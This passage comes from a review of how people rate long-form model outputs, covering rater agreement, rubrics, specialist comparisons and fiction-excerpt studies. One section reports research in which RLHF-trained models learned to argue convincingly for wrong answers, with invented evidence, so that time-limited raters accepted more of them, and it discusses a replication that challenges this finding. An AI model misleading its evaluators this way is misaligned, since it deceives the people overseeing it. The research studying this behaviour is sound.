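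More precise criteria might not help much, because the choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, and in 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. If a patient asks whether a drug is safe without mentioning their age or other medicines, one physician may accept a general answer and another may insist on a follow-up question.

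Questions that medicine has not settled produced no extra disagreement (13.4%). Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

Criteria written for one question may be easier to apply. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes/no criteria, many of which named specific drugs, doses or test results. Two groups of physicians made 82,500 matching decisions about models' answers. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 1 when the groups agree completely. Each group marked about half of the criteria as met, so the score corresponds to a kappa of very roughly 0.5.

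A long list of criteria can also include more than a good answer needs. Answers that other physicians wrote to 285 of the cases met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54% of the criteria as met in another set of answers, written by models. The models may have given more useful advice, but they may also have gained points by mentioning everything that could be relevant, which a busy doctor wouldn't do.

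Zheng and colleagues object to plain averages because an answer can collect points for scattered details while missing what matters. They give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of the 30 criteria, and increasing credit from ten upwards. But all the criteria have equal weight, so an answer can pass the threshold without meeting the most urgent one. They acknowledge that their score doesn't reflect how serious an error is.

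Rubrics for individual questions also take a lot of work. ClinConsensus needed 141 physicians to write and review its cases. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare research reports in pairs, then trained a model to write rubrics that favour the reports people preferred. Producing rubrics this way takes less work, but the rubrics may miss the same problems the raters missed. If people prefer a confident report with a factual error, a rubric that rewards confidence will match their choices.

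### Scores that a model drafts

A model can also do the first round of rating. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build model judges for long research reports. The organisers needed human scores for 640 reports with a median length of about 9,600 tokens. A language model retrieved evidence and drafted scores for comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following. Raters then reviewed the evidence and changed the scores where they thought it necessary.

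This saves work, but a rater who would have given a report 5 may see a draft score of 7 and settle on 6, or leave the 7 because it seems defensible. Accepting a score takes less effort than finding a reason to change it, especially with a report of this length. The overview doesn't give the share of draft scores that raters changed, so the influence of those drafts is unknown.

Deference would be especially harmful here because the organisers used the final scores to test other model judges. If raters keep a model's mistakes, a judge that makes the same mistakes will appear accurate. People rated readability without drafts, which allows a rough comparison. The winning judge's rankings correlated at 0.69 with the human rankings for both comprehensiveness and insight, but only 0.40 for readability.

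This difference could arise because raters deferred to the drafts, or because readability is more subjective. Ratings of instruction following also started from drafts, and their correlation was 0.54, while another team reached 0.52 for readability. A direct test would have some raters score the same reports without seeing the drafts. Organisers could also insert a few drafts with deliberately wrong scores and count how many of those scores raters leave unchanged.

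### One sentence at a time

In the game *RoFT*, players read a text one sentence at a time, in order, until they think a machine has taken over the writing. In the first trial, crowd workers read news articles that a 2019 model had continued. Among workers who passed an attention check, 15.8% of guesses identified the exact sentence where the model took over. Two workers who read the same text chose the same sentence 18.6% of the time.

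In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues later collected 21,646 judgements from university students, mostly on text by versions of GPT-2, including continuations of stories from WritingPrompts. Students found the exact sentence where the machine-written part began 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, even though two students counted as agreeing if they both stopped anywhere in the machine-written part.

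The study also had a positive control, in which a news article suddenly switched to an unrelated article. Students averaged 2.75 points out of 5 on these texts, compared with 2.08 overall and 1.31 for random guessing, but they still often failed to stop at the point where the subject changed.

Raters judged a sentence or less at a time in both this game and LongEval, but they agreed much less in the game. The two groups of raters also differed, but a likely reason is that LongEval's raters could check each clause against a source, while the students had to rely on their impression of how a machine writes. Dividing a text into small units won't produce much agreement if the question about each unit is vague.

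### Dividing a story

LongEval's raters read stories only to check summaries against them. A newly written story has no source to check against, and its author can invent anything. Krishna and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to coherence, one of the main things researchers want to know about a story.

Raters can still check whether a story contradicts itself, for example when a character dies in one scene and speaks in a later one. Neither sentence is wrong on its own, so the rater has to notice that the two conflict, and a story with 200 clauses has 19,900 possible pairs. Sampling makes contradictions harder to catch, because a rater who reads a random half of the clauses will see both parts of a given contradiction only about a quarter of the time.

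Plot and pacing are even harder to divide into small units. A slow scene in which soldiers wait for an attack may build tension, or it may bore readers who have just read three scenes like it. A rater who sees only that scene can't tell which. An ending may resolve a conflict that the story never introduced, even if every sentence in it is well written.

Instead of dividing the text, researchers can ask raters to judge each quality separately, as a later study did with AI research reports, or use a rubric with questions about the whole text, as another did with yes/no tests of creativity. An answer to "Does the ending follow from earlier events?" is easier to discuss than a score of 3 for plot. But the rater still has to read the entire story to answer, and the answers don't show how much a weak ending matters in an otherwise excellent story.

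SQuALITY's writers reviewed each other's answers first in small units, by marking typos and factual errors, and then as whole texts, by ranking three answers to the same question from best to worst. Each writer had already read the story and answered the questions, so reviewing 15 answers took only 20 to 30 minutes. Individual rankings matched the combined ranking for 76% of pairs, but this figure is inflated because the combined ranking included each reviewer's own. Raters of generated stories could similarly mark contradictions and then compare the complete stories for plot and pacing.

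## Seven fields: specialists compare answers in their own subject

The computer science students who compared ELI5 answers in 2021 said that subject specialists would do the job better. In 2023, Xu and colleagues hired people with degrees in seven fields, gave them pairs of answers to questions in their own subject and asked them to explain every choice in writing. The specialists noticed errors that most readers would miss, but they often disagreed about which answer was better.

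### Thirteen specialists

Xu and colleagues used Upwork to look for three specialists in each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial with five pairs of answers. Only 13 met the requirements and were willing to continue, so chemistry, law and technology had one specialist each.

Reddit users posted the questions on two forums, "Explain Like I'm Five" and AskHistorians, between July and December 2021. The training data for this version of GPT-3 ended before then, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

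Each field had 20 questions. For 10 of them (15 in history), specialists compared a GPT-3 answer with a highly upvoted human answer. For the rest, they compared a highly upvoted human answer with a less upvoted one. They had to choose one answer, but could mark the choice as difficult.

Specialists reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, compared with about two minutes per pair for the students. The specialists earned $3.25 per question, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. The study collected 260 judgements on 140 pairs for $845, and the trial would have added about $525 if all 35 candidates finished it.

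### Preferences by field

| Field | Specialists | Chose GPT-3 over a human answer | Chose the more upvoted human answer | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | none |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | none |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | 40% | none |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 80% | 0.65 |
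| Average of the fields | | 61.8% | 62.4% | |

Xu and colleagues conclude from the average of 61.8% that specialists slightly preferred GPT-3. This average gives every field the same weight, although law contributed ten judgements and history 45. Weighting every judgement equally gives 54% (78 of 145), which is less than one standard error from an even split. Weighting every question equally gives 59%. None of these is the correct average, because the result depends on how many questions the researchers took from each field.

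The differences between fields are more informative, but some depend on very few people. The 90% in law comes from one person, who chose GPT-3 nine times out of ten. In history, three people made the choices. Human history answers averaged 158 words across the study, compared with 85 for GPT-3's. Across all the fields, someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the specialists' choices 68% of the time. Longer answers have room to cover more, so the specialists may not have cared about length itself.

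GPT-3's answers were also compared with those of Reddit users, who may have put little effort into them. Nakano and colleagues had already distrusted this comparison for WebGPT, because people on the forum want original, simple explanations, which raters may not be looking for, and because the difference in style makes it easier to guess which answer came from a model. They put more weight on a comparison with people who had researched their answers in the same text-based browser as the model and also quoted their sources. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to these people's 56% of the time and to Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit answers were therefore probably weaker, although the instructions also differed.

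The comparison between two human answers was meant as a check on the specialists, who should usually prefer the more popular answer if votes reflect quality. They did in most fields, but not in physics or technology. The check is weak because most voters are not specialists, so when a specialist rejects a popular answer, the voters may be wrong.

### How often specialists agreed

All four kappas are below the conventional minimum of 0.67. They are also imprecise, because each field had only 20 questions. If two specialists pick each side equally often, agreeing on one more question raises kappa by 0.1, which equals the difference between economics and physics.

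Across the fields with more than one specialist, two specialists chose the same answer about 80% of the time. WebGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, but they could choose a tie and often compared answers from similar models. Xu and colleagues' specialists also agreed less when one answer came from GPT-3 than when people had written both. Knowing the subject may have improved agreement, but these figures can't show by how much.

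### What the raters wrote about

Specialist knowledge is most useful when a wrong answer sounds right. One question was whether the body absorbs all blood clots. A Reddit user with a clotting disorder replied that blood thinners speed up absorption. The biology specialist pointed out that thinners can't break down clots.

Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations by specialists and 50 by WebGPT's raters, whom they describe as crowd workers, to find out whether the two groups look for different things. Specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and WebGPT's raters 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the specialists' explanations and six of the others. WebGPT's raters more often based their choice on whether an answer was concise or specific, qualities they could judge without much knowledge of the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both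 groups.

Some of these differences may come from the task. The specialists filled in a form that listed points to compare, including factual errors and whether each answer covered every part of the question. WebGPT's raters could skip the explanation. Specialists wrote 174 words on average and the other raters 46, so the specialists had room to mention more points.

The groups also judged different questions and different systems. WebGPT and the people it competed with worked from sources, so their answers may have contained fewer errors to mention. The gap in completeness, about 1.6 standard errors, could be chance. The gap in accuracy is too large to be chance, but the form could explain part of it. A direct test would have both groups judge the same pairs of answers with the same form.

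### A complete answer with one error

Xu and colleagues, like Amidei and colleagues, think raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake. They argue that specialists weigh the qualities of an answer differently, so an overall preference is a poor target for evaluation, and researchers should assess qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately.

Suppose someone asks why we have leap years. Answer A explains that the Earth takes about 365.24 days to orbit the Sun, that an extra day every four years slightly overcorrects for this, and that most century years therefore have no leap day. But it credits the century rule to Julius Caesar instead of Pope Gregory XIII. Answer B explains only the extra day every four years, but makes no errors.

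Two specialists might both give A 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for completeness, and give B 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. If accuracy makes up a share w of the overall score and completeness the rest, the totals are:

A = 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w

B = 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w

A is better if w is less than two-thirds, and B is better if w is more. Two specialists who agree on every rating will still choose different answers if one sets w at 0.5 and the other at 0.8, and a pairwise comparison would record only that they disagreed.

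But the specialists may also disagree about how serious the error is. If one of them gives A only 2 for accuracy, separate ratings will show where they disagree but won't resolve the disagreement. An overall preference can also be clear even when the answers have different strengths. If a complete answer about medicine recommends a fatal dose, nearly everyone will prefer a correct partial answer, whatever weights they normally use.

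Xu and colleagues' examples don't all fit their explanation. Two physicists compared answers about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One answer used the analogy of ocean waves combining into a new pattern. One physicist liked the analogy because it was easy to picture, but the other rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. Xu and colleagues treat this as a difference in what the physicists valued. But the analogy was about waves combining, which both kinds can do, so the objection may just have been irrelevant.

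In another case, two biologists chose the same answer about how sperm cells form but disagreed about what the answers contained. One wrote that both gave nearly the same information, while the other wrote that the rejected answer lacked detail.

The study can't show how common either situation was, because nobody rated accuracy and completeness separately. Someone choosing between two systems still needs an overall verdict, and separate ratings help only if that person knows how to combine them.

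### Combining separate ratings

Two years later, in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the weights from people's ratings. They collected two human answers and two ChatGPT answers to each of 300 ELI5 questions. Three crowd workers rated each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers selected 201 workers from 700 candidates and gave them ten web pages per question to help check facts.

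Workers rated factuality and overall acceptability from 0 to 3. For the amount of information they chose −1 (too little), 0 (about right) or 1 (too much), and they rated formality in the same way, from too casual to too formal. Kamoda and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts acceptability from the other ratings. With the labels matched to these scales, it is:

acceptability = 3 − 2.05 × (3 − factuality) / 3 − 0.74 × |information| − 0.34 × |formality|

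The vertical bars mean that too much and too little lower the score by the same amount. An answer with ideal ratings scores 3. On answers not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the workers' acceptability ratings. As on Storium, this may be partly because a single general impression of an answer influenced all of a worker's ratings.

The leap year answers show how the weights affect a score. If A gets 2 for factuality because of its error but has the right amount of information, it scores 3 − 2.05 / 3, or 2.32. If B is fully accurate but has too little information, it scores 3 − 0.74, or 2.26, almost the same as A. If the error in A is serious enough for a factuality rating of 1, A drops to 1.63, well below B.

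Kamoda and colleagues describe factuality as by far the most important quality. Its weight is nearly three times that of information, but that weight is for a drop from 3 points to 0. A one-point drop has a weight of 0.68, slightly less than the weight for having too much or too little information.

Their data also allow a test of Xu and colleagues' explanation. If people disagree overall mainly because they weigh qualities differently, they should agree more closely about each quality. Krippendorff's alpha was:

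| Rating | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Amount of information | 0.50 |
| Overall acceptability | 0.48 |
| Formality | 0.37 |
| Factuality | 0.31 |

Crowd workers agreed less about whether an answer was accurate than about whether it was acceptable. Specialists might have agreed more about the facts, but the result shows that asking about one quality at a time doesn't guarantee better agreement, even when that quality should be fairly objective.

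The main text of the paper reports a much higher alpha of 0.74, calculated by pooling all four kinds of rating. This is misleading because the scales differ. If two raters chose factuality ratings of 2 or 3 at random, and formality ratings of −1 or 0 at random, they would agree only that factuality ratings are higher numbers than formality ratings. Yet pooling their ratings would give an alpha of 0.90, if alpha takes the distance between ratings into account.

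The exact weights may not matter much when a model provides the ratings. GPT-4's single overall score had a correlation of 0.70 with the workers' acceptability ratings. When GPT-4 rated the three qualities separately, the weighted formula had a correlation of 0.72, and equal weights did slightly better. But on pairs from the WebGPT study and the 2021 student study, equal weights did 3 to 5 points worse than the fitted ones. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that errors in GPT-4's individual ratings hid the benefit of better weights.

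The benefit of separate scores also varies with the questions. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate 2,079 answers by seven models for correctness and informativeness. They then compared GPT-4's judgments when it gave one overall score and when it gave separate scores. Separate scores followed the human ratings more closely for six of the seven models on ambiguous factual questions, all seven on open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers, and only three on questions about recent Wikipedia pages. The people had also rated specific qualities, so GPT-4's task was more like theirs when it gave separate scores.

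### Choosing by comparison with a reference text

Researchers can define the overall choice more narrowly instead of splitting it up. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this for *LFQA-E*, a collection of 7,323 pairwise comparisons in English and Chinese. They gave raters a reference text for each question. Raters picked out the key information in the text, checked which of two answers contained more of it, and chose that answer or a tie. The instructions covered only factuality and completeness.

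Two raters judged each pair, and Cohen's kappa was about 0.65, as high as in Xu and colleagues' best field. The ten raters had a relevant background or coursework, and could start only after reaching 90% consistency on 35 trial items. This screening may have raised agreement as much as the reference text did. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and raters earned $2 per question, which involved four to six comparisons, or roughly $3 to $4 an hour.

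The quality of the references is less certain. Teachers and professors wrote the Chinese references for examinations. The English ones are the top-ranked answers on "Explain Like I'm Five", and raters reviewed them for completeness. Even after this review, a good answer that takes a different approach may lose to one that repeats the reference.

The researchers used answers by GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3 because they expected raters to have great difficulty telling apart answers by stronger models, such as GPT-4o. The agreement figure therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on current models. The researchers also had GPT-4o clean up and paraphrase the human answers, so raters did not see exactly what people had written.

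### 1.3 million judgements from votes

*LFQA-HP-1M* is far larger than any of these collections, with 1.3 million human preferences. Jahan and colleagues took all of them from three existing sources and used a language model to remove prompts that were not suitable questions.

One source was Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. It had about 36,000 judgements. Another was the data released by Xu and colleagues, which had about 17,000, nearly all from WebGPT. Even if all of these passed the filter, they would make up about 4% of the total, so at least 96% came from the third source, SHP-2, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange.

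SHP-2 records a preference for an answer when it was posted later than another and still got a higher score. The later answer had less time to collect votes, so its higher score is some evidence that readers liked it more. But many voters may have read only one of the two answers, and nobody had to check either. In Xu and colleagues' study, specialists chose the more upvoted answer in 74 of 115 judgements (64%), so votes are at best a rough guide to what a specialist would prefer.

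The source of the judgements may also explain why factuality had a weight of only 0.05 in Jahan and colleagues' model, compared with 0.59 for coherence and 0.41 for completeness. About 70% of the sample behind these weights came from votes. Factuality had the largest weight in Kamoda and colleagues' formula, but their workers had to rate it explicitly and had web pages for checking facts. Errors in Jahan and colleagues' automatic factuality scores could also have lowered its weight. Either way, weights derived from one group of raters may not suit another.

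### When raters approve wrong answers

Separate ratings are of little use if raters can't tell whether an answer is true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers using this method usually train a reward model to predict which outputs people will like, then train the main model to get high scores from it.

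The model in the main experiment was a small version of Llama 2, from 2023. It answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. Just reading the passage would take about 15 minutes.

The training didn't make the model more accurate, but raters accepted its wrong answers more often. The share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general preferences. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

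A later replication casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the reward model never received the passage and that the main model received only the beginning of it during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, this wasn't enough to work out the answer, so training could teach the model to sound right but was unlikely to make its answers more accurate. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the experiment with human raters.

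The original researchers defend their design as realistic in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that shortened inputs are common in training and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. But the original paper never mentioned these restrictions, and the replication suggests that they caused much of the effect. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading.

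The raters' mistakes don't depend on how the model learned to write persuasive arguments. With three minutes per answer, they accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers as correct. Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether each answer was correct, and suggest testing whether raters who give more detailed feedback would be harder to fool. A separate accuracy rating might direct attention to the facts, but raters would still need enough time or knowledge to check them.

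## Fiction excerpts: trained writers and general readers disagree

Judgments of fiction can't be checked against facts, so a study's result may depend on whom the researchers ask. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how trained writers and general readers judged the same pairs of human and AI excerpts. The trained writers mostly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers leaned towards the AI ones.

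### Fifty authors, 450 words at a time

The trained raters in this study write fiction themselves, unlike the language teachers who rated WritingPrompts stories. Nearly all of the 28 had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American university. They also wrote the human excerpts. For each assignment, they had to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, and were given 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

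The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Raters saw a human and an AI excerpt without labels and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. Three trained writers and 19 general readers judged each of 150 pairs, and no writer judged their own work.

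No excerpt was longer than 450 words. The summary supplied the events, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot. Readers also can't judge from such a short passage whether a character develops or an ending follows from what came before. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice and style that a writer must sustain in a longer work. That is a reasonable aim, but the study doesn't test whether a model can sustain voice and style at that length.

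A New York Times quiz from March 2026 has the same limitation. More than 86,000 readers compared short human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. A post on FlowingData (2026), a website about data visualisation, points out that such short passages don't require sustained coherence and suggests that human writers would probably still do better in longer ones.

### What the odds ratios mean

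The researchers tested the models first with instructions alone, then after fine-tuning, which means further training, here on an author's books. These were the results for writing quality:

| AI excerpts | Raters | Odds ratio | Chose the AI excerpt | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Instructions only | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
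| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours AI and one below 1 favours the human writers. It is easy to misread here because of how the paper calculates it. If raters choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of that choice are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are (1 − p) / p. The paper divides the first by the second:

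odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means ordinary odds of √0.13, or 0.36. The trained writers chose about 36 AI excerpts for every 100 human ones, which gives the 27% in the table. The general readers' odds ratio of 1.82 means odds of √1.82, or 1.35, so they chose about 135 AI excerpts for every 100 human ones. The probabilities the paper reports for the fine-tuned models (58% and 70%) fit the same formula.

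For writing quality, the trained writers chose the human excerpt about 2.8 times as often as the AI one, although the paper describes their results as six- to eight-fold preferences for human excerpts. That ratio is still a large majority, and the trained writers' disagreement with the general readers is far too large to be due to chance.

Kappa was higher for trained writers than for general readers. Two trained writers chose the same excerpt in roughly 77% of pairs, compared with 61% expected by chance. Two general readers did so in about 55% of pairs, compared with 51% by chance. One general reader's choice is therefore almost no help in predicting another's, although the average of the general readers' 2,850 judgements is fairly precise.

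Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this low agreement and attribute it to diverse tastes. Some of it may also come from hurried reading. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 450-word excerpts takes more than three minutes at an ordinary pace. Random clicking can't explain a preference for AI, because it would push the result towards 50%, but skimming might if the AI excerpts were easier to skim. The researchers also asked raters to explain each choice in two or three sentences and excluded people who had a chatbot write the explanations, so raters had to pay at least some attention.

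### Training on an author's books

For the second test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors as e-books and divided them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the passages that the writers had to imitate out of the training data.

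Trained writers now preferred the AI excerpts too, though only slightly. The 95% confidence interval for their choices runs from about 52% to 63%. Their preference was much stronger on style, where they chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, compared with 80% for general readers. The paper's statement that agreement among the trained writers increased after fine-tuning is true only of quality. For style, kappa fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54.

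One reason for the change may be that fine-tuning removed the usual signs of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose an excerpt written from instructions alone if Pangram identified it more strongly as AI. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship. The writers may have disliked the clichés, or they may have marked excerpts down because they recognised them as machine writing, and one later admitted that "you want to always be picking the person."

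The fine-tuned models supplied only 30 excerpts, each compared with three human ones, so a few unusually good or bad excerpts could affect the result. Still, raters as a whole chose the AI excerpt more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors. The test of instructions isn't perfectly matched to the test of fine-tuning, since it used three models and 20 more authors. But when the researchers compared the two methods author by author, fine-tuning improved the AI's results for quality for 24 of the 30.

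### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) followed up with the same 28 writers and a smaller group of 131 general readers. Its figures differ from the first paper's because it counts the majority vote for each pair instead of individual choices. When the AI had only instructions, trained writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and general readers in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, trained writers preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs and general readers in 68.9%. The trained writers' kappas match those in the first paper, so these appear to be the same judgements, not an independent replication. The general readers' 44.0% is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which is weak support for the paper's claim that they consistently preferred AI.

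The follow-up adds an analysis of the explanations. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and mentioned emotional impact without saying what had caused it. Trained writers wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and more often pointed to particular lines, images or choices of narrator.

Two writers compared two imitations of the French author Annie Ernaux, both describing a working-class child in an expensive restaurant. One excerpt keeps explaining that the narrator feels out of place. In the other, she watches a girl eat yogurt and says that she didn't know what yogurt was. Both writers objected to the explaining in the first and preferred the second because it lets the reader notice the difference in class. The paper gives several such examples but doesn't count how often writers independently found the same fault.

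A general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". That is a fair description of what it was like to read the passage, but it would be a poor reason to call the imitation inaccurate, because Wallace is famous for very long sentences.

A few weeks later, 21 of the writers discussed their judgements in interviews, after learning which excerpts a model had written. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Another said that when pieces are short and lack context, readers often follow their first reaction and favour whatever seems more polished. Showing short excerpts without context may therefore have led even trained writers to favour the qualities that general readers mentioned. But the writers had just learned that they had preferred a model's writing, so they also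 had a motive to criticise their earlier criteria.

### Fourteen tests of creativity

If raters choose different texts because they value different things, researchers can try to settle in advance what raters should judge. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues did this in *Art or Artifice?* (2023) with 14 yes/no tests for short stories. They started from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which measure how many ideas people produce, how varied and original the ideas are, and how much detail they contain. Eight people with experience of writing or teaching fiction suggested 126 ways to apply these four dimensions to a story, and the researchers grouped the suggestions into the 14 tests. One test is whether the plot has turns that are both surprising and appropriate, and another is whether the story has a second level of meaning below the surface.

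Ten other specialists, including creative writing lecturers, literary agents and writers with MFAs, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. Three specialists judged each story and gave a reason for every answer. Each set of four stories took 2 to 2.5 hours to judge and paid $80.

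The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude 1.3, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5. These models are long obsolete, and *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a writing assistant, notes that newer models seem to write better fiction. The 2023 comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. They had to follow another author's plot, and because their stories were too short, the researchers made them expand their drafts up to 20 times. This padding could easily have damaged the pacing, one of the qualities the raters judged.

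The study included no stories by amateurs, partly because the researchers found it hard to define an amateur and feared that crowd workers would use chatbots. The results therefore show how the models compare with some of the world's best-known authors, but not with an ordinary writer.

Fleiss' kappa for the individual tests averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. The raters agreed more on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. However, the *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 of the 14 tests on average, while the models' stories passed between one and four. Raters who recognised only this gap would produce a high correlation, even if they disagreed about which of two GPT-4 stories was better.

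A fixed question can still leave room for interpretation. One of the two tests with the lowest agreement is whether the parts of a story form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", but a story can be unified but dull. For another test, on originality, the specialist has to predict whether an average reader would get a new idea from the story, although no average readers took part.

The tests also don't suit every kind of fiction. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a study of stories that people and models wrote together, adapts the four dimensions for shorter texts. The original tests were meant for edited stories of at least about 1,000 words, and several of them measure things that a very short story doesn't contain.

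### Six criteria for crowd workers

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) takes its criteria from research on what makes a good story. It applies them to HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories based on 96 prompts from WritingPrompts. Each prompt has one human story and one from each of ten systems, of which GPT-2 was the best. Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on every criterion, with the human story alongside for comparison.

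| Criterion | What the rater judges | Agreement (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the story matches the prompt | 0.48 |
| Coherence | How much sense it makes | 0.29 |
| Empathy | How well the reader understood the character's emotions | 0.34 |
| Surprise | How surprising the ending was | 0.28 |
| Engagement | How much the reader engaged with the story | 0.46 |
| Complexity | How elaborate the story is | 0.56 |

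The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between stories, with the rest coming from the raters. The values in the table apply to the average of three ratings, which is more reliable than a single one. The usual conversion for one rater is:

ICC for one rater = ICC for three / (3 − 2 × ICC for three)

The figures are only 0.11 for surprise and 0.30 for complexity. The low figure for coherence is striking because coherence sounds much less subjective than engagement.

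Some of the six criteria overlap considerably, although Chhun and colleagues describe them as non-redundant. Kendall's tau between coherence and engagement was 0.62 for individual stories, compared with 0.16 between relevance and surprise. The overlap is understandable, because a reader who can't follow a story is unlikely to become absorbed in it. But it means that averaging all six scores partly counts the same thing twice.

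The scores may also reflect the taste of very few people. Three crowd workers supplied 2,490 of the 3,168 sets of ratings (more than 78%). A new group using the same six definitions could produce noticeably different averages. The gap between human stories, which averaged 3.76, and GPT-2's, which averaged 2.73, is large enough that most groups would probably find it, but smaller differences between systems are less reliable.

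### A separate set of weights for each reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that researchers should study these differences between readers instead of averaging them away. They start with a table of six earlier comparisons that seem to contradict each other. General readers preferred AI to average writers of film synopses in one comparison and to famous poets in another. Literary specialists preferred professional authors in two others. Creative writing students rated models and students about equally, and the comparison that used a language model as the rater showed no difference between AI and average writers.

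To explain the conflict, Marco and colleagues combined five collections with 1,471 texts and 101 readers, including HANNA and the 14 creativity tests. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. Their basic model of how reader j values text i is:

U(j, i) = w(j, 1) × x(i, 1) + w(j, 2) × x(i, 2) + … + w(j, 17) × x(i, 17)

Each x is a feature of the text and each w is the weight the reader gives it. For example, the two specialists rate the leap year answers identically but give accuracy different weights. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted readers' choices better than simple weighted sums did, so the researchers trained a forest for each reader. They used each feature's importance in the forest as a substitute for its weight.

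Grouping readers with similar weights produced two profiles. Most of the general readers were in the first group, whose members gave the most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Most of the specialists were in the second, whose members gave more weight to variety of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes in emotion. The creative writing students were divided between the two. The grouping didn't use the readers' backgrounds, so its match with their expertise is some evidence that the profiles are real.

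But the texts differed along with the readers:

| Texts | Human writers | Raters | Choices favouring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to film databases | 68 business students | 58% |
| Comic stories from a single prompt | Writing students | 10 writing students | 23% |
| Film synopses of about 600 words | The novelist Patricio Pron | 6 literary specialists | 13% |
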